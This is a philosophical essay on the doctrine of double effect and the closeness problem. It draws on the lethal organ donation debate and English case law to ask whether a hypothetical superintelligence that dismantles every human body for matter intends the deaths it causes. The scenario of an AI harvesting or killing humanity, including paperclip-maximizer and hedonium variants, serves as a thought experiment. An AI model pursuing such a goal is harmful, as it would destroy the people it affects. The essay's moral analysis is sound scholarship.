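Some opponents of lethal donation accept that the surgeon need not intend to kill. McCarthy and Watt, in *Consensual lethal organ harvesting*, say that whether people can intend one thing without intending another closely linked to it is an empirical question about their psychology. A doctor may treat a patient for cancer knowing that the treatment will make her infertile, without intending her infertility. They think it possible for a donor to intend to give up her heart without intending to die.

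Their longer article, *Double effect donation or bodily respect?*, takes a more extreme example from the philosopher J. L. A. Garcia. An insane man believes a demon lives in a football stadium, and he sets off a bomb there to frighten it with the noise. He knows many people will die, but he does not intend to kill them. McCarthy and Watt conclude that we should work out what people intend before asking whether they act rightly.

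Their answer to the second question is an absolute no for lethal donation. They hold that it is wrong to operate on an innocent person while foreseeing that the operation will cause death or serious permanent harm and do nothing for that person's health. Neither the person's consent nor the benefit to others changes this. For example, a surgeon may not amputate a volunteer's healthy leg to teach medical students the technique, even if everybody regrets the resulting disability. The father in Camosy and Vukov's example also does wrong in offering his heart, because he has no reason to expect a replacement.

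This principle combines what the agent intends with what the agent foresees. Foreseeing a death cannot be enough to make an act wrong, because then it would be wrong to refuse a burdensome treatment or die as a martyr. Intending to remove an organ is not enough either, because a deluded surgeon who believed that people flourish without kidneys would be doing something morally different from a surgeon who knew the truth.

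McCarthy and Watt call the foreseen harm an "unintended morally determinative aspect" of the act, a feature that the agent does not aim at but that settles whether the act is wrong. Their example is a robber who shoots his victim at point-blank range as a quick way to bring him down and take his valuables. The robber may not aim at the man's death, and he certainly does not shoot him because he is innocent, but the death and the innocence both help to make the shooting murder. Lethal donation therefore fails Mangan's first condition, because the operation is wrong in itself, however large the benefit.

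If their principle covers surgeons, it presumably also covers harvesting, which destructively invades the body and brings its victims no benefit. They say that a lethal donor treats her body "as if that living body were already a corpse". They could accept that the machine does not intend the deaths, since it would process a planet of corpses in the same way, and still object that it treats living people as though they were dead. That objection would still apply if the machine turned the atoms into hedonium.

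They openly accept that their position makes it wrong to throw oneself on a grenade, because this uses the body as a "mere fleshy resource". On their view, a father may leap at a murderous motorcyclist and try to wrestle him off the bike, even if it kills him, but he may not put his body in front of the bike to shield his son. At least one of them is drawn to the common view that such sacrifices are admirable.

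McCarthy and Watt defend this with an example. Fire is climbing towards a room full of people, and only the stronger ones can get out through the skylight. One of the strong men goes to the stairs and sets himself alight, because only the smoke and a certain mass of burning flesh will set off the sprinklers in time. McCarthy and Watt expect this to appal their readers, and see no obvious reason to accept lethal donation but reject what the man does. Some readers may be appalled and still think him a hero. They could restrict the principle to what people do to others without their consent. It would then still condemn harvesting, but not the man on the stairs or the soldier.

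### Seeing an intention or disapproving of an act

The philosopher Lawrence Masek used to support the dead donor rule. In 2025 he argued against it in *Non-consequentialist and egalitarian objections to the dead donor rule*, without relying on consequentialism or denying that dying patients have full moral status. He explains his reasons in *Why I changed my mind about the dead donor rule* with a story about a woman who has a few days to live and has arranged to leave her liver to her son. The only painkiller that will help her would slow her breathing and kill her. The hospital ethicist tells her that even Catholic opponents of euthanasia accept such a death as a side effect. The drug would also damage her liver, so she asks the doctors to transplant it first. The ethicist refuses, and she asks why doctors may kill her as a result of relieving her pain but may not risk killing her as a result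 of saving her child.

Masek looked for a principle that would answer her and found that each one forbade too much. If doctors may never do one patient serious and permanent harm to benefit another, they may not take a kidney from a living donor. If they may never fatally harm one patient to benefit another, they may not perform a caesarean that saves the baby but shortens the mother's life, even if both would die without it. A third principle, which forbids any harm that would be fatal if nothing else killed the patient first, rules out domino liver transplants, in which an older patient receives a liver that would kill them only after several decades.

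Omelianchuk would dispute the comparison with painkillers. He cites evidence that doctors who give them properly do not hasten death, and argues that a painkiller does not work through harm to the patient's breathing, whereas a transplant works through the injury to the donor. This distinction between the two injuries is fair, but it does not affect Masek's main claim about death, because the transplant does not work through the donor's death.

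Masek supports that claim by arguing that what a person intends explains the person's action, and that the fact that removing an organ kills or harms the donor does not always explain why a surgeon removes it. He concludes that the surgeon does not always intend to kill or harm the donor. The word "always" matters because Masek agrees that a patient who donates a vital organ to end her suffering by dying does intend her death. His conclusion covers harm as well as death, so he would reject Omelianchuk's claim that the surgeon at least intends an injury.

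The commentaries that followed mostly defended the rule without showing that the surgeon intends to kill. McCarthy's *Dead donor rule* (2026) says that Masek seems correct about intention but objects on grounds of bodily integrity. *Principle consistency is not practice justification* (2026) grants that his argument largely succeeds against the principles he examines but says it proves less than it appears to. *Attention not consistency* (2026) questions whether medical practice needs to follow consistent general principles.

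Two other papers are more critical of Masek's account of intention. *Dead donor rule unfazed* (2026) argues that he uses words such as "harm" and "death" ambiguously, and that his theory of action "does not inspire trust", which transplant policy requires. Public trust is a good reason for a hospital to keep the rule, but it is not evidence of what a surgeon intends. *Beyond inconsistency* (2026) calls Masek's assumptions about intention contentious and bases the rule on the difference between allowing a death and exploiting it for medical benefit. This difference does not obviously favour the rule, because a surgeon who waits for a donor to die before taking the heart also makes use of the death, while one who operates on a living donor uses the body and does not need the death.

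Masek thinks so many people still feel sure that the surgeon intends to kill because they mistake their moral intuition that the surgeon acts wrongly for an insight into the surgeon's intention. Knobe's finding that disapproval affects judgments of intention fits this explanation. In his best-known experiment, published in 2003, he gave people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company. The chairman hears that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care about the environment and wants as much profit as he can get, and the programme goes ahead. Of those who read this version, 82 per cent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Others read a version in which the programme would help the environment and the chairman cared just as little. Only 23 per cent of them said that he helped it intentionally.

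The chairman has the same goal and the same indifference in both stories, so people's answers seem to differ because of what they thought of the side effect. People disapprove of the surgeon and admire the soldier on the grenade, so a similar bias could explain why they say that the surgeon intends to kill and the soldier does not intend to die.

But the experiment gives Masek only limited support. Knobe asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and people may say yes without thinking that the harm was his end or his means. They may only mean that he did it knowingly and is to blame for it. Knobe later argued that moral judgment is part of our ordinary concept of intentional action, not a mistake in applying it. Disapproval also doesn't have to be what separates the surgeon from the soldier, since Omelianchuk can point to the difference between cutting a body open and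 shielding others with it. To test Masek's explanation, we would need to ask people who approve of lethal donation whether the surgeon intends the death.

### Killing for a body in English law

English judges considered the use of a human body as material in *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884). After their yacht sank, Tom Dudley, Edwin Stephens and two others drifted in an open boat with almost no food or water. Nearly three weeks later Dudley, with Stephens's agreement, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was already very weak. The survivors lived on his flesh and blood until a ship rescued them four days later. The court held that necessity was no defence to murder and sentenced both men to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison. Foot thought it would be reasonable to kill one person if everyone was otherwise certain to die, though we might respect someone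 who refused.

The judges did not need to ask whether the sailors used the boy's death or only his body. The sailors wanted food, and would presumably have eaten him if he had died on his own the day before. On the narrow conception of a means, they could claim that they intended only to get his flesh. Finnis and colleagues would say that they intended his death, because Dudley chose killing as his way of getting it. This answer does not apply to the harvester, because it does not kill people first and then use their bodies.

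The later case of *R v Woollin* (1998) concerned a death that the defendant did not want. Stephen Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son on to a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull. The House of Lords said that where a defendant's purpose was not to kill or seriously injure, a jury may find the intention needed for murder only if death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from what he did and he knew this. The trial judge had spoken only of a "substantial risk", so the Lords replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter.

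Under *Woollin*, a jury could find that a surgeon who removed a donor's heart with no means of replacing it intended the donor's death, because he would know that death was virtually certain. The donor's consent would be no defence to murder in English law. The same reasoning would apply to a harvester if a court could try one. But because the rule allows a jury to find intention from foresight of a near-certain death, it also covers oblique intention, and the tactical bomber could satisfy it too. A conviction would therefore not show that the deaths were among the harvester's means.

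### Consent, numbers and survival

Almost everyone in the debate about lethal donation assumes a willing donor, but a superintelligence that harvests people has not asked for their consent. This makes its conduct much harder to justify. Camosy and Vukov compare the donor to a martyr who gives up life out of love, and the people the machine takes apart have made no such gift. But the lack of consent does not change what the machine intends. Tännsjö's doctor carries out the same steps on an unsuspecting patient as Bronner's surgeon does on a volunteer, and the patient's death contributes no more to the doctor's plan than the volunteer's does to the surgeon's. Someone who thinks that the surgeon does not intend to kill should say the same of the doctor, and explain what he does wrong in some other way.

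The number of victims does not affect whether the deaths are intended either. If one death is a side effect of taking one body apart, then eight billion deaths are side effects of taking apart eight billion bodies. But the killing becomes harder to justify when it includes everyone. A surgeon who kills one donor may save several patients, whereas a machine that harvests everyone leaves no humans to benefit, so only something like hedonium could outweigh the deaths. Opponents of consequentialism who refuse to trade one life for five are unlikely to accept that exchange.

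Whether the victim could survive matters to the argument about intention. A donor without a heart can stay alive on a machine for a while, and a second heart might arrive. In domino transplants, surgeons plan to replace the organ they remove. The harvester wants all the matter in the body, which leaves nothing for a machine to support. Its victims could survive only if something like a copy of their minds existed elsewhere, and it is disputed whether a copy would be the same person.

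Omelianchuk's objection that we cannot plan on miracles is stronger against the harvester than against the surgeon. The harvester's defender can reply that the atoms would be just as useful if the victim miraculously survived. But the surgeon's defender can also point out that removing a heart and killing the donor are different events, since one sometimes happens without the other. It is much less clear that taking a whole living body apart and killing the person are different events.

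## Whether taking a body apart is the same thing as killing

On the strict reading, the harvester intends to take bodies apart but does not intend the deaths. Anyone who disagrees has to solve the closeness problem by naming a relation between the dismantling and the deaths that makes the deaths intended too. That relation must also hold between blowing up the man in the cave and killing him, and between bombing civilians to make them look dead and killing them, but not between turning a trolley away from five people and killing the one on the other track, or between bombing a factory and killing its neighbours. If it held in the factory case, both pilots would intend the deaths they cause, and the doctrine would no longer distinguish them.

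We also have to be able to identify the relation without first deciding which acts are wrong. In *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, Delaney (2006) warns against what he calls "backsolving", which is judging that one bombing is permissible and another is not, and then classifying their effects as intended or foreseen so that the doctrine yields those verdicts. The doctrine can't explain the verdicts if we used them to apply it.

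Pruss replies to the terror bomber that he makes civilians look dead by killing them. This reply works only where the deaths are a step towards something else, and Delaney discusses a case of Mark Johnston's where they are not. An evil enemy in an impregnable fortress watches screens that show only whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets. The other side detonates weapons over some small towns, and the enemy surrenders. The explosions change what the screens show, and the deaths contribute nothing to the surrender. Harvesting has the same structure, because taking bodies apart supplies the matter and the deaths contribute nothing to obtaining it.

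### Certain and inevitable harm

One proposal is that a harm is too close to be merely foreseen when it is certain. The deaths from harvesting would then count as intended, because a superintelligence would be almost certain of them. But a driver who turns a trolley onto a side track may be just as sure that the man there will die. FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, replies that her certainty shows only that she foresees his death. A certainty criterion would also make a machine's intentions depend on how well it predicts. A planner that forecast every consequence of its project would intend all of them, including the deaths from waste heat, while a less able planner that did the same things would intend fewer.

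Jonathan Bennett examined this proposal and its relatives in *The Act Itself* (1995) and rejected nearly all of them. If a harm is too close whenever the intended means makes it causally inevitable, the harms in the trolley and factory cases again count as intended. Logical entailment is a stricter test, but FitzPatrick points out that it misses central cases, since a crushed skull does not logically entail a death. Nor does a dismantled body, because the person could, without contradiction, survive by a miracle. Markoc, who reviews the criteria in a 2016 thesis, adds that entailment counts too much as intended. Someone who saves five people knows that five is a prime number, but she does not intend to save a prime number of people.

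The criterion also fails to separate the cases if we ignore miracles and consider only possibilities close to the actual world. A person never survives in those possibilities when a machine takes her whole body apart, but Markoc observes that a man trapped on the track never survives a speeding trolley in them either.

Even if dismantling a person is the same act as killing her, it does not follow that anyone who intends the one intends the other. On a view associated with Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, an agent who kills a man by turning a trolley performs one act, which we can describe as turning the trolley or as killing the man. Bennett saw that if this were enough to make the killing intended, the driver would intend it as surely as the cavers do. Distinguishing events more finely creates the opposite problem. *Plans and their Accomplishment* explains that a terror bomber could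 then claim that the event he intends is the civilians' deaths as a means to ending the war, rather than simply their deaths.

Markoc takes a looser criterion from Bennett, on which an agent intends a harm if the act occurring without the harm is something "the plain man would call inconceivable". The plain man would surely find it inconceivable that a person could survive a machine reducing their body to its elements. But he would say the same of the man under the trolley, and his answers change with what he knows. Markoc notes that before penicillin, hardly anyone could conceive of surviving gangrene. If people came to believe that a computer could preserve a mind, then by this criterion a harvester might cease to intend deaths merely because the public's beliefs had changed.

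Ralph Wedgwood tried to improve on the plain man by replacing him with a virtuous person who knows general truths, such as that it is normally harmful to be in the path of a trolley, but not the particular facts of the case. According to Markoc's account of the view, an agent intends something bad if this person would expect the intended state of affairs to be bad and it is. The virtuous person would certainly be horrified to hear that someone had taken a living woman apart, but would also be horrified to hear that someone had sent a trolley towards a trapped man. Markoc finds no principled reason to describe the second case more blandly. He also objects that an agent's intention should not depend on success. If the machine had tried to copy the woman's mind first, then under Wedgwood's criterion, whether it intended to kill her would depend on whether the copying had worked.

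Bennett eventually accepted that the distinction between intending and foreseeing harm matters slightly to morality, but only when the harm is likely rather than inevitable. If he was right, it does not matter morally whether the harvester intends the deaths, because they are certain. FitzPatrick disagrees. He thinks the tactical bomber differs morally from the terror bomber even when both know that civilians will die.

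### What a death consists in

FitzPatrick believes that Bennett overlooked the right relation, which is constitution. On his account, a harm is too close to an intended means when the means constitutes the harm rather than merely causing it. Dynamite causes the man in the cave to blow apart, and his blowing apart constitutes his death rather than causing it as a further event. FitzPatrick compares this to an archer who cannot aim at a spot on a target without also aiming at the target, because the spot is part of it. The trolley's change of direction, by contrast, causes a death later and somewhere else.

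He also requires that the agent know of the relation and that it be natural rather than conventional. If a university makes any student with an F in a course ineligible for financial aid, having the F constitutes being ineligible. But a teacher who dislikes the rule can give a student the F they earned without intending the loss of aid, and can hold the university responsible for that consequence because it made the rule. The harvester has no such excuse, because a person's death when a machine dismantles her doesn't depend on any institution's rule.

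The account leaves room for some unintended killings. In one of FitzPatrick's examples, a woman cuts an attacker on Monday to distract him while she escapes, knowing that he will bleed to death because no medical help is available. He dies on Tuesday. The cut and the death are separate events, so she can intend one without the other. A surgeon who removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb can likewise intend the removal without intending the death of the fetus, even if the two are nearly simultaneous, because the removal happens to the womb and the death happens to the fetus. FitzPatrick compares this to pulling away a plank that someone is standing on. The person falls at once, but removing the plank does not constitute the injury.

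When a superintelligence harvests a person's body, it acts on that body and intends to destroy it, and the person dies in the course of the destruction. The explosion in the cave has the same features, so the deaths from harvesting are intended under FitzPatrick's criterion.

This verdict is harder to defend once we ask when the victim dies. Suppose the machine works slowly and begins with her legs. She might bleed to death on the first day, after which the machine would be dismantling a corpse. Her death would then resemble the attacker's, as a later effect of an earlier injury. If the machine started with her brain, the injury itself would constitute her death. It would be strange if the machine intended to kill her only when it started with the brain. FitzPatrick could answer that the machine intends to destroy the whole body, not merely to make the first cut, and that destroying the whole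 body constitutes destroying the person, whatever the order. He suggests such an answer when he discusses a bomber who obliterates an area containing civilians in order to kill one militant. FitzPatrick says that destroying the area constitutes destroying the people in it, much as erasing a computer file erases the text it contains.

But the criterion also counts civilian deaths in area bombing as intended, while many defenders of the doctrine would call them a side effect. The civilians' presence is useless to the bomber, who would drop the same bomb if they had left. FitzPatrick accepts this result, though he thinks that a bomber who deliberately seeks out civilians typically does something worse. By the same reasoning, a machine that broke up the Earth's crust for metal would intend the deaths of everyone living on it, even if it had no use for human bodies.

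Markoc takes natural constitution to mean that one thing brings about another through the laws of physics under normal conditions. He objects that it would then be only a kind of causation, and that the driver's turn would constitute the death on the side track. Markoc admits that FitzPatrick gives examples but no definition, and that this reading is his own. It fits the examples poorly, since FitzPatrick treats the trolley as a model of mere causation. Still, the lack of a definition makes it hard to tell whether removing a heart constitutes a death or causes one.

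The other objection, that an agent can intend one thing without intending another thing it constitutes, is more damaging. Saving five people is saving a prime number of people, but someone can intend to save five without intending to save a prime number. The stuttering witness described by Finnis and colleagues, who intends to speak but not to stutter, is another example, this time involving something the agent regrets. If the witness is a genuine counterexample, FitzPatrick needs a further reason to treat deaths differently from stutters. He could say that she does intend to stutter, but that is hard to believe when she is struggling not to.

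Delaney proposes that when two effects are close enough, our ordinary concept of intention does not allow us to separate them, and a rational agent who intends one intends the other. In his example, which resembles harvesting, two safe-crackers trapped in a vault plan to dismember a fat man who is blocking their air. Delaney says that they intend to kill him, although killing him seems to be no part of their means. He relies on what he calls "felt closeness" and does not try to analyse it, so he endorses the notion only with reservations. He expects anyone who finds it hopelessly vague to remain unconvinced. Felt closeness may also be a poor guide to harvesting, because people who are horrified by an act may feel that its parts are closer together than they are.

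### By-products of the intended process

In *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023), the legal scholar Jake Bronsther argues that an agent often intends a causal process with particular ingredients. When the agent foresees that a by-product will result directly from this process, the by-product is morally equivalent to something intended. Bronsther does not try to show that the terror bomber intends the deaths. The sophisticated terror bomber, who wants the civilians only to look dead, intends a process that involves blowing them up, so they are ingredients of it. The tactical bomber intends a process that involves blowing up a factory, and the civilians nearby are not among its ingredients.

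Human bodies are the main ingredient of harvesting, and the deaths result directly from what the machine does to them, so they are as hard to justify as intended deaths. Deaths from boiling oceans are easier to justify, because the machine's industry would run the same way on an uninhabited planet. Bronsther thus separates the two kinds of death without having to claim that the machine has any use for the deaths themselves. A strict reader could accept his whole description of the machine's plan and disagree only about how much weight the by-products deserve.

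If by-products are equivalent to intended outcomes, other acts become hard to justify as well. The soldier on the grenade intends his body to absorb the blast, and he foresees that his death will result directly from this. McMahan's defender, who can stop her attacker only with a flame-thrower, intends to engulf him in flames. On this view, the soldier's act is morally equivalent to suicide and the defender's to deliberate killing, unless consent or the attacker's guilt makes the difference. Many people will be content to say that it does, but then intention no longer explains why these acts are permissible, as followers of Aquinas hoped it would.

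Bronsther's criterion also depends heavily on the word "directly". The woman with the knife foresees that her attacker will die a day after she cuts him, and it is unclear whether a day of bleeding makes his death indirect. If it does, Bronsther still has to explain how close a by-product must be to the process, which was the original problem. The line between ingredients and surroundings can also be unclear. A fetus in a cancerous womb is inside what the surgeon removes, although it contributes nothing to the cure.

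### What the plan accomplishes

Pruss imagines a literal-minded magnate who will give billions to famine relief if you go into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see. The first mammal you see is the zookeeper. You know he is human but don't care, and you shoot him because he is a mammal, so his being human doesn't explain your action. Pruss concedes that, on the best account of intention, you intend to kill a mammal but not a human being, and he concludes that the doctrine should not rest on intention.

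Pruss puts accomplishment in its place. When an agent's plan succeeds, the particular things in the world that fulfil it are the agent's accomplishments, however the agent described them beforehand. The mammal's death fulfils your plan, and that mammal is the zookeeper, so you have accomplished the death of a human being. Under Pruss's revised principle, an action is intrinsically wrong because of a resulting evil if and only if it accomplishes that evil, and the evil must be bad in itself, not merely because of what it leads to. A separate rule, that it is wrong to try to do wrong, covers failed attempts.

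Pruss's principle answers the earlier worry about a machine that plans entirely in terms of atoms. On his view, a machine that takes apart a woman has accomplished the dismantling of a woman, however it represents her. He distinguishes accomplishing something from being guilty of it. A man who gasses what he takes to be a noisy rat next door, and kills his neighbour, has done something wrong but may not be culpable for her death. The principle also applies to whoever gives the orders. If a chief executive says "do whatever it takes" and means it, and a subordinate wins the contract by bombing a rival's offices, the executive has accomplished the bombing. Someone who told a superintelligence to obtain matter by any means would likewise accomplish the harvest.

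Whether the machine accomplishes deaths is a separate question. Pruss holds that an effect is always distinct from its cause. When someone pushes a bystander in front of a trolley to stop it, the plan requires his body to absorb the trolley's energy. That absorption causes his death but is distinct from it, so the agent has not accomplished the death. Pruss still condemns the push, because the absorption of energy is a grave danger to the bystander's life, and it is typically wrong to accomplish such a danger to an innocent person who has not consented. Turning the trolley, by contrast, only sends it along another track, which is dangerous because of the further fact that a man is there.

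Harvesting puts non-consenting people in the gravest danger, so it fails this test even if dismantling merely causes death. Pruss also mentions decapitation as a cause of death that is an evil in itself. Dismantling presumably is too, since it includes decapitation and much else. His account therefore gives the firmest condemnation of harvesting, but it condemns the machine for what it does to living bodies and leaves open whether the deaths are part of the machine's plan.

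Pruss admits that he has no theory of how to tell one accomplishment from another. If we divide them too finely, the terror bomber again doesn't count as intending the deaths, but if we divide them too coarsely, even the tactical bomber does. Pruss answers Bennett's version of this dilemma by distinguishing an explosion from the deaths it causes. That works for factories, but for a body in the middle of an explosion, it is much less obvious where the cause ends and the death begins.

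### Doing without a criterion

Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, a chapter of a book defending double effect, argues that philosophers have exaggerated the problem and that the doctrine does not need a criterion of closeness. His account of intentional action follows Anscombe's, which many people think makes the problem especially hard. Anscombe denied that agents can choose their intentions by an inner act of directing them. In a passage quoted by FitzPatrick, she says that circumstances and "the immediate facts about the means you are choosing" dictate which descriptions of their intentions agents must admit. If she is right, a machine that chooses dismantling as its method must admit that it intends to take a living person apart. Whether it must also admit that it intends her death is less clear, since that is the point in dispute.

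Strict readers also need no criterion, because they accept the conclusions that others find absurd. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, says that an effect can be unintended even if the agent is certain of it and cannot causally separate it from the means. Her first reason is that what people choose shapes their character in a way that what they merely accept does not, because they set their will on what they choose and count themselves as failing if it does not happen. Her second is that people control what they choose, while the effects of their actions also depend on other people and the rest of the world. Her third is that nobody could obey an absolute rule against damaging human goods as a side effect. For example, someone who spends an evening writing a paper may slightly damage a friendship, but seeing friends instead would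 leave the paper unwritten.

These reasons are a problem for anyone who wants a criterion. They explain why it matters what an agent sets out to do, but the harvester does not set out to cause deaths and would not consider itself to have failed if someone survived. The best rationale for the doctrine therefore supports the strict reading, on which the harvester does not intend the deaths. FitzPatrick, Delaney and Bronsther each give a verdict that more people will accept, but they need to explain why a harm that contributes nothing to a plan should be treated as if it contributed.

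In *So Close, Yet So Far* (2015), Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless also reject a number of recent solutions to the closeness problem, and they take these failures as strong evidence that it cannot be solved. They suspect that the deeper cause is the doctrine itself. The rationale they think fits it best is that people should not aim at evil, and they consider this rationale irredeemably flawed. They would stop looking for a relation between the intended means and the harm, and would prefer a principle like Quinn's, which depends on whether the agent intended to involve the victims in something that the agent foresaw would harm them.

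Stuchlik replied to them in *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017). *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* distinguishes several objections called the closeness problem and argues that the strongest may be a dilemma formed from two of them, which nobody has solved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that the problem has no clear resolution.

Repeated failures to solve a problem are some evidence that it can't be solved, but weaker evidence if we never needed an exact criterion. FitzPatrick observes that we can tell day from night despite dusk, and that grey areas would defeat the distinction only if the cases we care about always fell inside them. Taking a whole body apart seems to be a clear case of closeness, since if anything is too close to a death to separate from it, this is. Nelkin and Rickless's objection to the rationale is harder to answer,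 because it applies to the clear cases as well.

### Four ways to take matter from a person

Varying what the machine does makes the criteria easier to compare. It might remove one of a woman's vital organs and leave the rest of her body. It might replace her atoms one at a time with others of the same kind, as her metabolism already does with many of them. It might dismantle her whole body at once, or do so after copying her mind into a computer. She does not die when the machine replaces her atoms one at a time, so there is no intended death under any criterion. The table applies the accounts to the other three variants, which the accounts themselves do not discuss.

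| Account | A vital organ, with no replacement | The whole body at once | The whole body, after copying the mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Death intended | Death intended | Depends on whether the person is certain to die |
| FitzPatrick | Unclear | Death intended | Death intended if the machine knows that the copy is someone else |
| Bronsther | As bad as an intended death | As bad as an intended death | As bad as an intended death if the machine foresees one |
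| Pruss | A grave danger to life, wrong without consent | Probably an evil in itself, apart from the death | Probably the same evil, even if the person survives |
| Moschella | Death not intended | Death not intended | Death not intended |

It is unclear how FitzPatrick's criterion applies to removing an organ, because the case falls between the explosion in the cave and the cut on Monday. A person whose heart is removed dies within minutes, but her dying is a further process after the removal, and a machine or a second heart could prevent it.

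One could argue, though none of these authors does, that harvesting a whole body is more closely tied to death than removing an organ is. The woman whose atoms the machine replaces one by one weighs 70 kilograms. By the end, the machine has taken 70 kilograms of matter from her and put 70 kilograms back. She is still alive, but because a living body needs carbon where there was carbon and oxygen where there was oxygen, the machine has gained nothing of any element. To gain all the matter in her body, it must take that matter and put nothing comparable in its place, which leaves her without a body. If a human being cannot live without a body, the machine's plan requires that she not be alive.

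Organ removal differs from harvesting bodies for matter because better medicine could save every donor without depriving any recipient of an organ. A donor can live with another heart or a pump. Replacing the bodies of a harvest's victims, however, would use up as much matter as the machine had gained, so their deaths result from the machine's goal rather than from a lack of medical technique.

The argument also removes an excuse that the sophisticated terror bomber has, that his plan doesn't require his victims to stay dead. Bennett had a similar example of a politician who breaks up a trade union to prevent a strike at Christmas and foresees that the union will never recover. But if the harvester builds a victim's atoms into something meant to last, it needs them to stay there, and so it needs the victim's body to be gone for good. Markoc imagines surgeons who take a man's organs only to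 scan them as models for artificial ones, and who put them back after he has died. They could return the organs because they wanted only information about their shape, whereas the harvester wants the matter itself and can't return it without abandoning its goal.

This argument applies only to a machine that wants as much matter as possible, as the paperclip maximizer does. A machine that wanted less could take both of the woman's legs, about a third of her weight, and leave her alive. It could even keep her brain working in a tank, if the equipment was light enough, and still use most of her body. A machine that wanted particular isotopes could exchange the two grams or so of deuterium in her body for ordinary hydrogen, and she would probably never notice.

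A more serious objection is that the machine can need something that rules out her survival without intending her death. Strict readers will say that the absence of her body explains how the machine gets its material but her being dead explains nothing, so the argument gives them no reason to change their minds. Its premise about entailment would not help, because entailment fails as a criterion of closeness.

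The net-matter argument does help FitzPatrick. His criterion had trouble with a harvester that begins with the feet, because the first injury might only cause the death, not constitute it. The net-matter argument explains why the machine's means is the removal of the whole living body rather than any single cut, so the order of the cuts makes no difference. The death of an embodied person consists, at least partly, in the loss of that living body. Someone who accepts that intending a thing involves intending what it constitutes therefore has better grounds for saying that the harvester intends to kill than for saying that the transplant surgeon does.

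If a copy of a person's mind is the same person, the machine can take her body apart without killing her. It can then have nearly all the matter in her body while she goes on living, provided that the computer running the copy is lighter than she was. Its plan requires the end of a human organism but not the end of a person. People have long disagreed about whether a copy would be her. Those who think that a person continues wherever her memories and character do may say yes, while those who think that a person is a living animal will say no. But if the scan does her no harm and she wakes up while the computer is already running the copy, it is difficult to claim that she will survive being taken apart.

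Pruss argues against the view that persons are not animals but die because their animals die. On that view, a killer could claim to accomplish only the animal's death. Pruss thinks such a killer is so clearly a murderer that we should reject the view. But this argument does not refute someone who believes that a person can survive the animal's death as a copy.

The machine might also be wrong about whether taking a body apart kills the person. Suppose it sincerely but falsely believes that copies preserve people, and it scans everyone, takes them apart, and leaves eight billion replicas. FitzPatrick's criterion applies only when the agent knows that what it intends constitutes the harm, so this machine would not intend any of the deaths. Pruss would still call the act wrong and would treat the machine's mistake as affecting only its guilt.

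## Using people without aiming at their deaths: atoms, land and waste heat

A harvester that takes a woman apart for her carbon uses her, whether or not it intends her death. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, bases his version of the doctrine of double effect on whether an agent intends to affect someone in a way that does harm them, rather than on whether the agent intends the harm itself or something close to it. Anyone who accepts this version can judge the harvester without first solving the closeness problem.

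Quinn calls agency direct when an agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they are harmed at least partly as a result. Agency is indirect if the agent does not intend to involve the victims in this way, or if the involvement he intends does not contribute to their harm. Muir (2001) notes in *A Defence of the Doctrine of Double Effect* that, on this view, the agent need only intend something for someone or other, not for anyone in particular.

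The terror bomber wants his bombs to explode among the civilians, even if, as he may say, he needs them only to look dead. Because the explosions kill them, his agency is direct. The tactical bomber does not aim to affect the people who live near the factory, so his agency is indirect. The harvester resembles the terror bomber because it intends to dismantle its victims' bodies for material, though their deaths may be useless to it.

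Direct agency can be opportunistic or eliminative. An opportunistic agent benefits from the victims' presence, as the terror bomber does. In another of Quinn's examples, doctors who lack the resources to treat everyone with a new and deadly disease deliberately leave the most stubborn cases untreated so that they can study how the disease develops. Doctors who leave the same patients untreated because the resources will cure more people elsewhere are not using those patients. An eliminative agent gains nothing from the victims' presence and acts to get them out of the way, like a surgeon who crushes a child's skull to clear the birth canal.

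Muir doubts that the two groups of doctors make a fair comparison. The researchers spend their money on the investigation, so the patients they could easily have cured also go untreated. We might condemn them for that without thinking about whether they used anyone.

Quinn thinks direct agency is harder to justify because the agent sees the victims as "material to be strategically shaped or framed by his agency". Those words are literally true of a machine that builds things out of people, though Quinn was not writing about raw material. An indirect agent may also do wrong by treating the victims' lives as less important than the goal, but a direct agent also assumes that the victims are available to serve that goal. Quinn's view rests on the Kantian ideal that we should treat each person, as far as possible, "as existing only for purposes that he can share".

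Quinn illustrates the difference with bomb shelters. If the civilians have good ones, the terror bomber can succeed only if they stay outside, so he depends on something they could refuse him. The tactical bomber would not mind if they took cover. Likewise, a harvester would lose the matter in people's bodies if they could escape its reach, but a machine that merely overheated the planet would lose nothing.

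Quinn's version of the doctrine is not absolute, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so a large enough benefit could still justify turning people into hedonium.

### The same plan on an empty planet

Muir applies the distinction to the bombers by asking whether their purposes would be just as well served if no civilians were there. Only the tactical bomber's would be. We can ask the same question about a machine by imagining that it carries out its plan on an uninhabited Earth, and some formal tests of machine intention do something similar. The table gives the answers for five plans that Quinn did not discuss.

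| What the machine does | How the plan would go if no one were there | Kind of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks out bodies for their matter | Worse, because it would have less material | Direct and opportunistic |
| Processes the Earth's whole crust with people in it | Worse, by a minute amount | Disputed |
| Kills people to clear them off land it wants | Better, because the land would already be clear | Direct and eliminative |
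| Builds over land as if no one were there | The same | Indirect |
| Heats the planet until people die | The same | Indirect |

The middle column helps identify the kind of agency but doesn't define it. A plan could go better without people even if the machine did nothing in order to remove them, or worse without them even if it had never set out to use them.

Seeking out bodies is the easiest plan to classify. The machine's agency is direct because on an empty planet it would have no reason to build equipment to find and collect people. This is still true if it takes only a woman's legs and she survives, because losing her legs harms her. Quinn's principle also covers ways of using people that leave their bodies alone, such as holding them hostage, but McCarthy and Watt's rule about bodily integrity does not.

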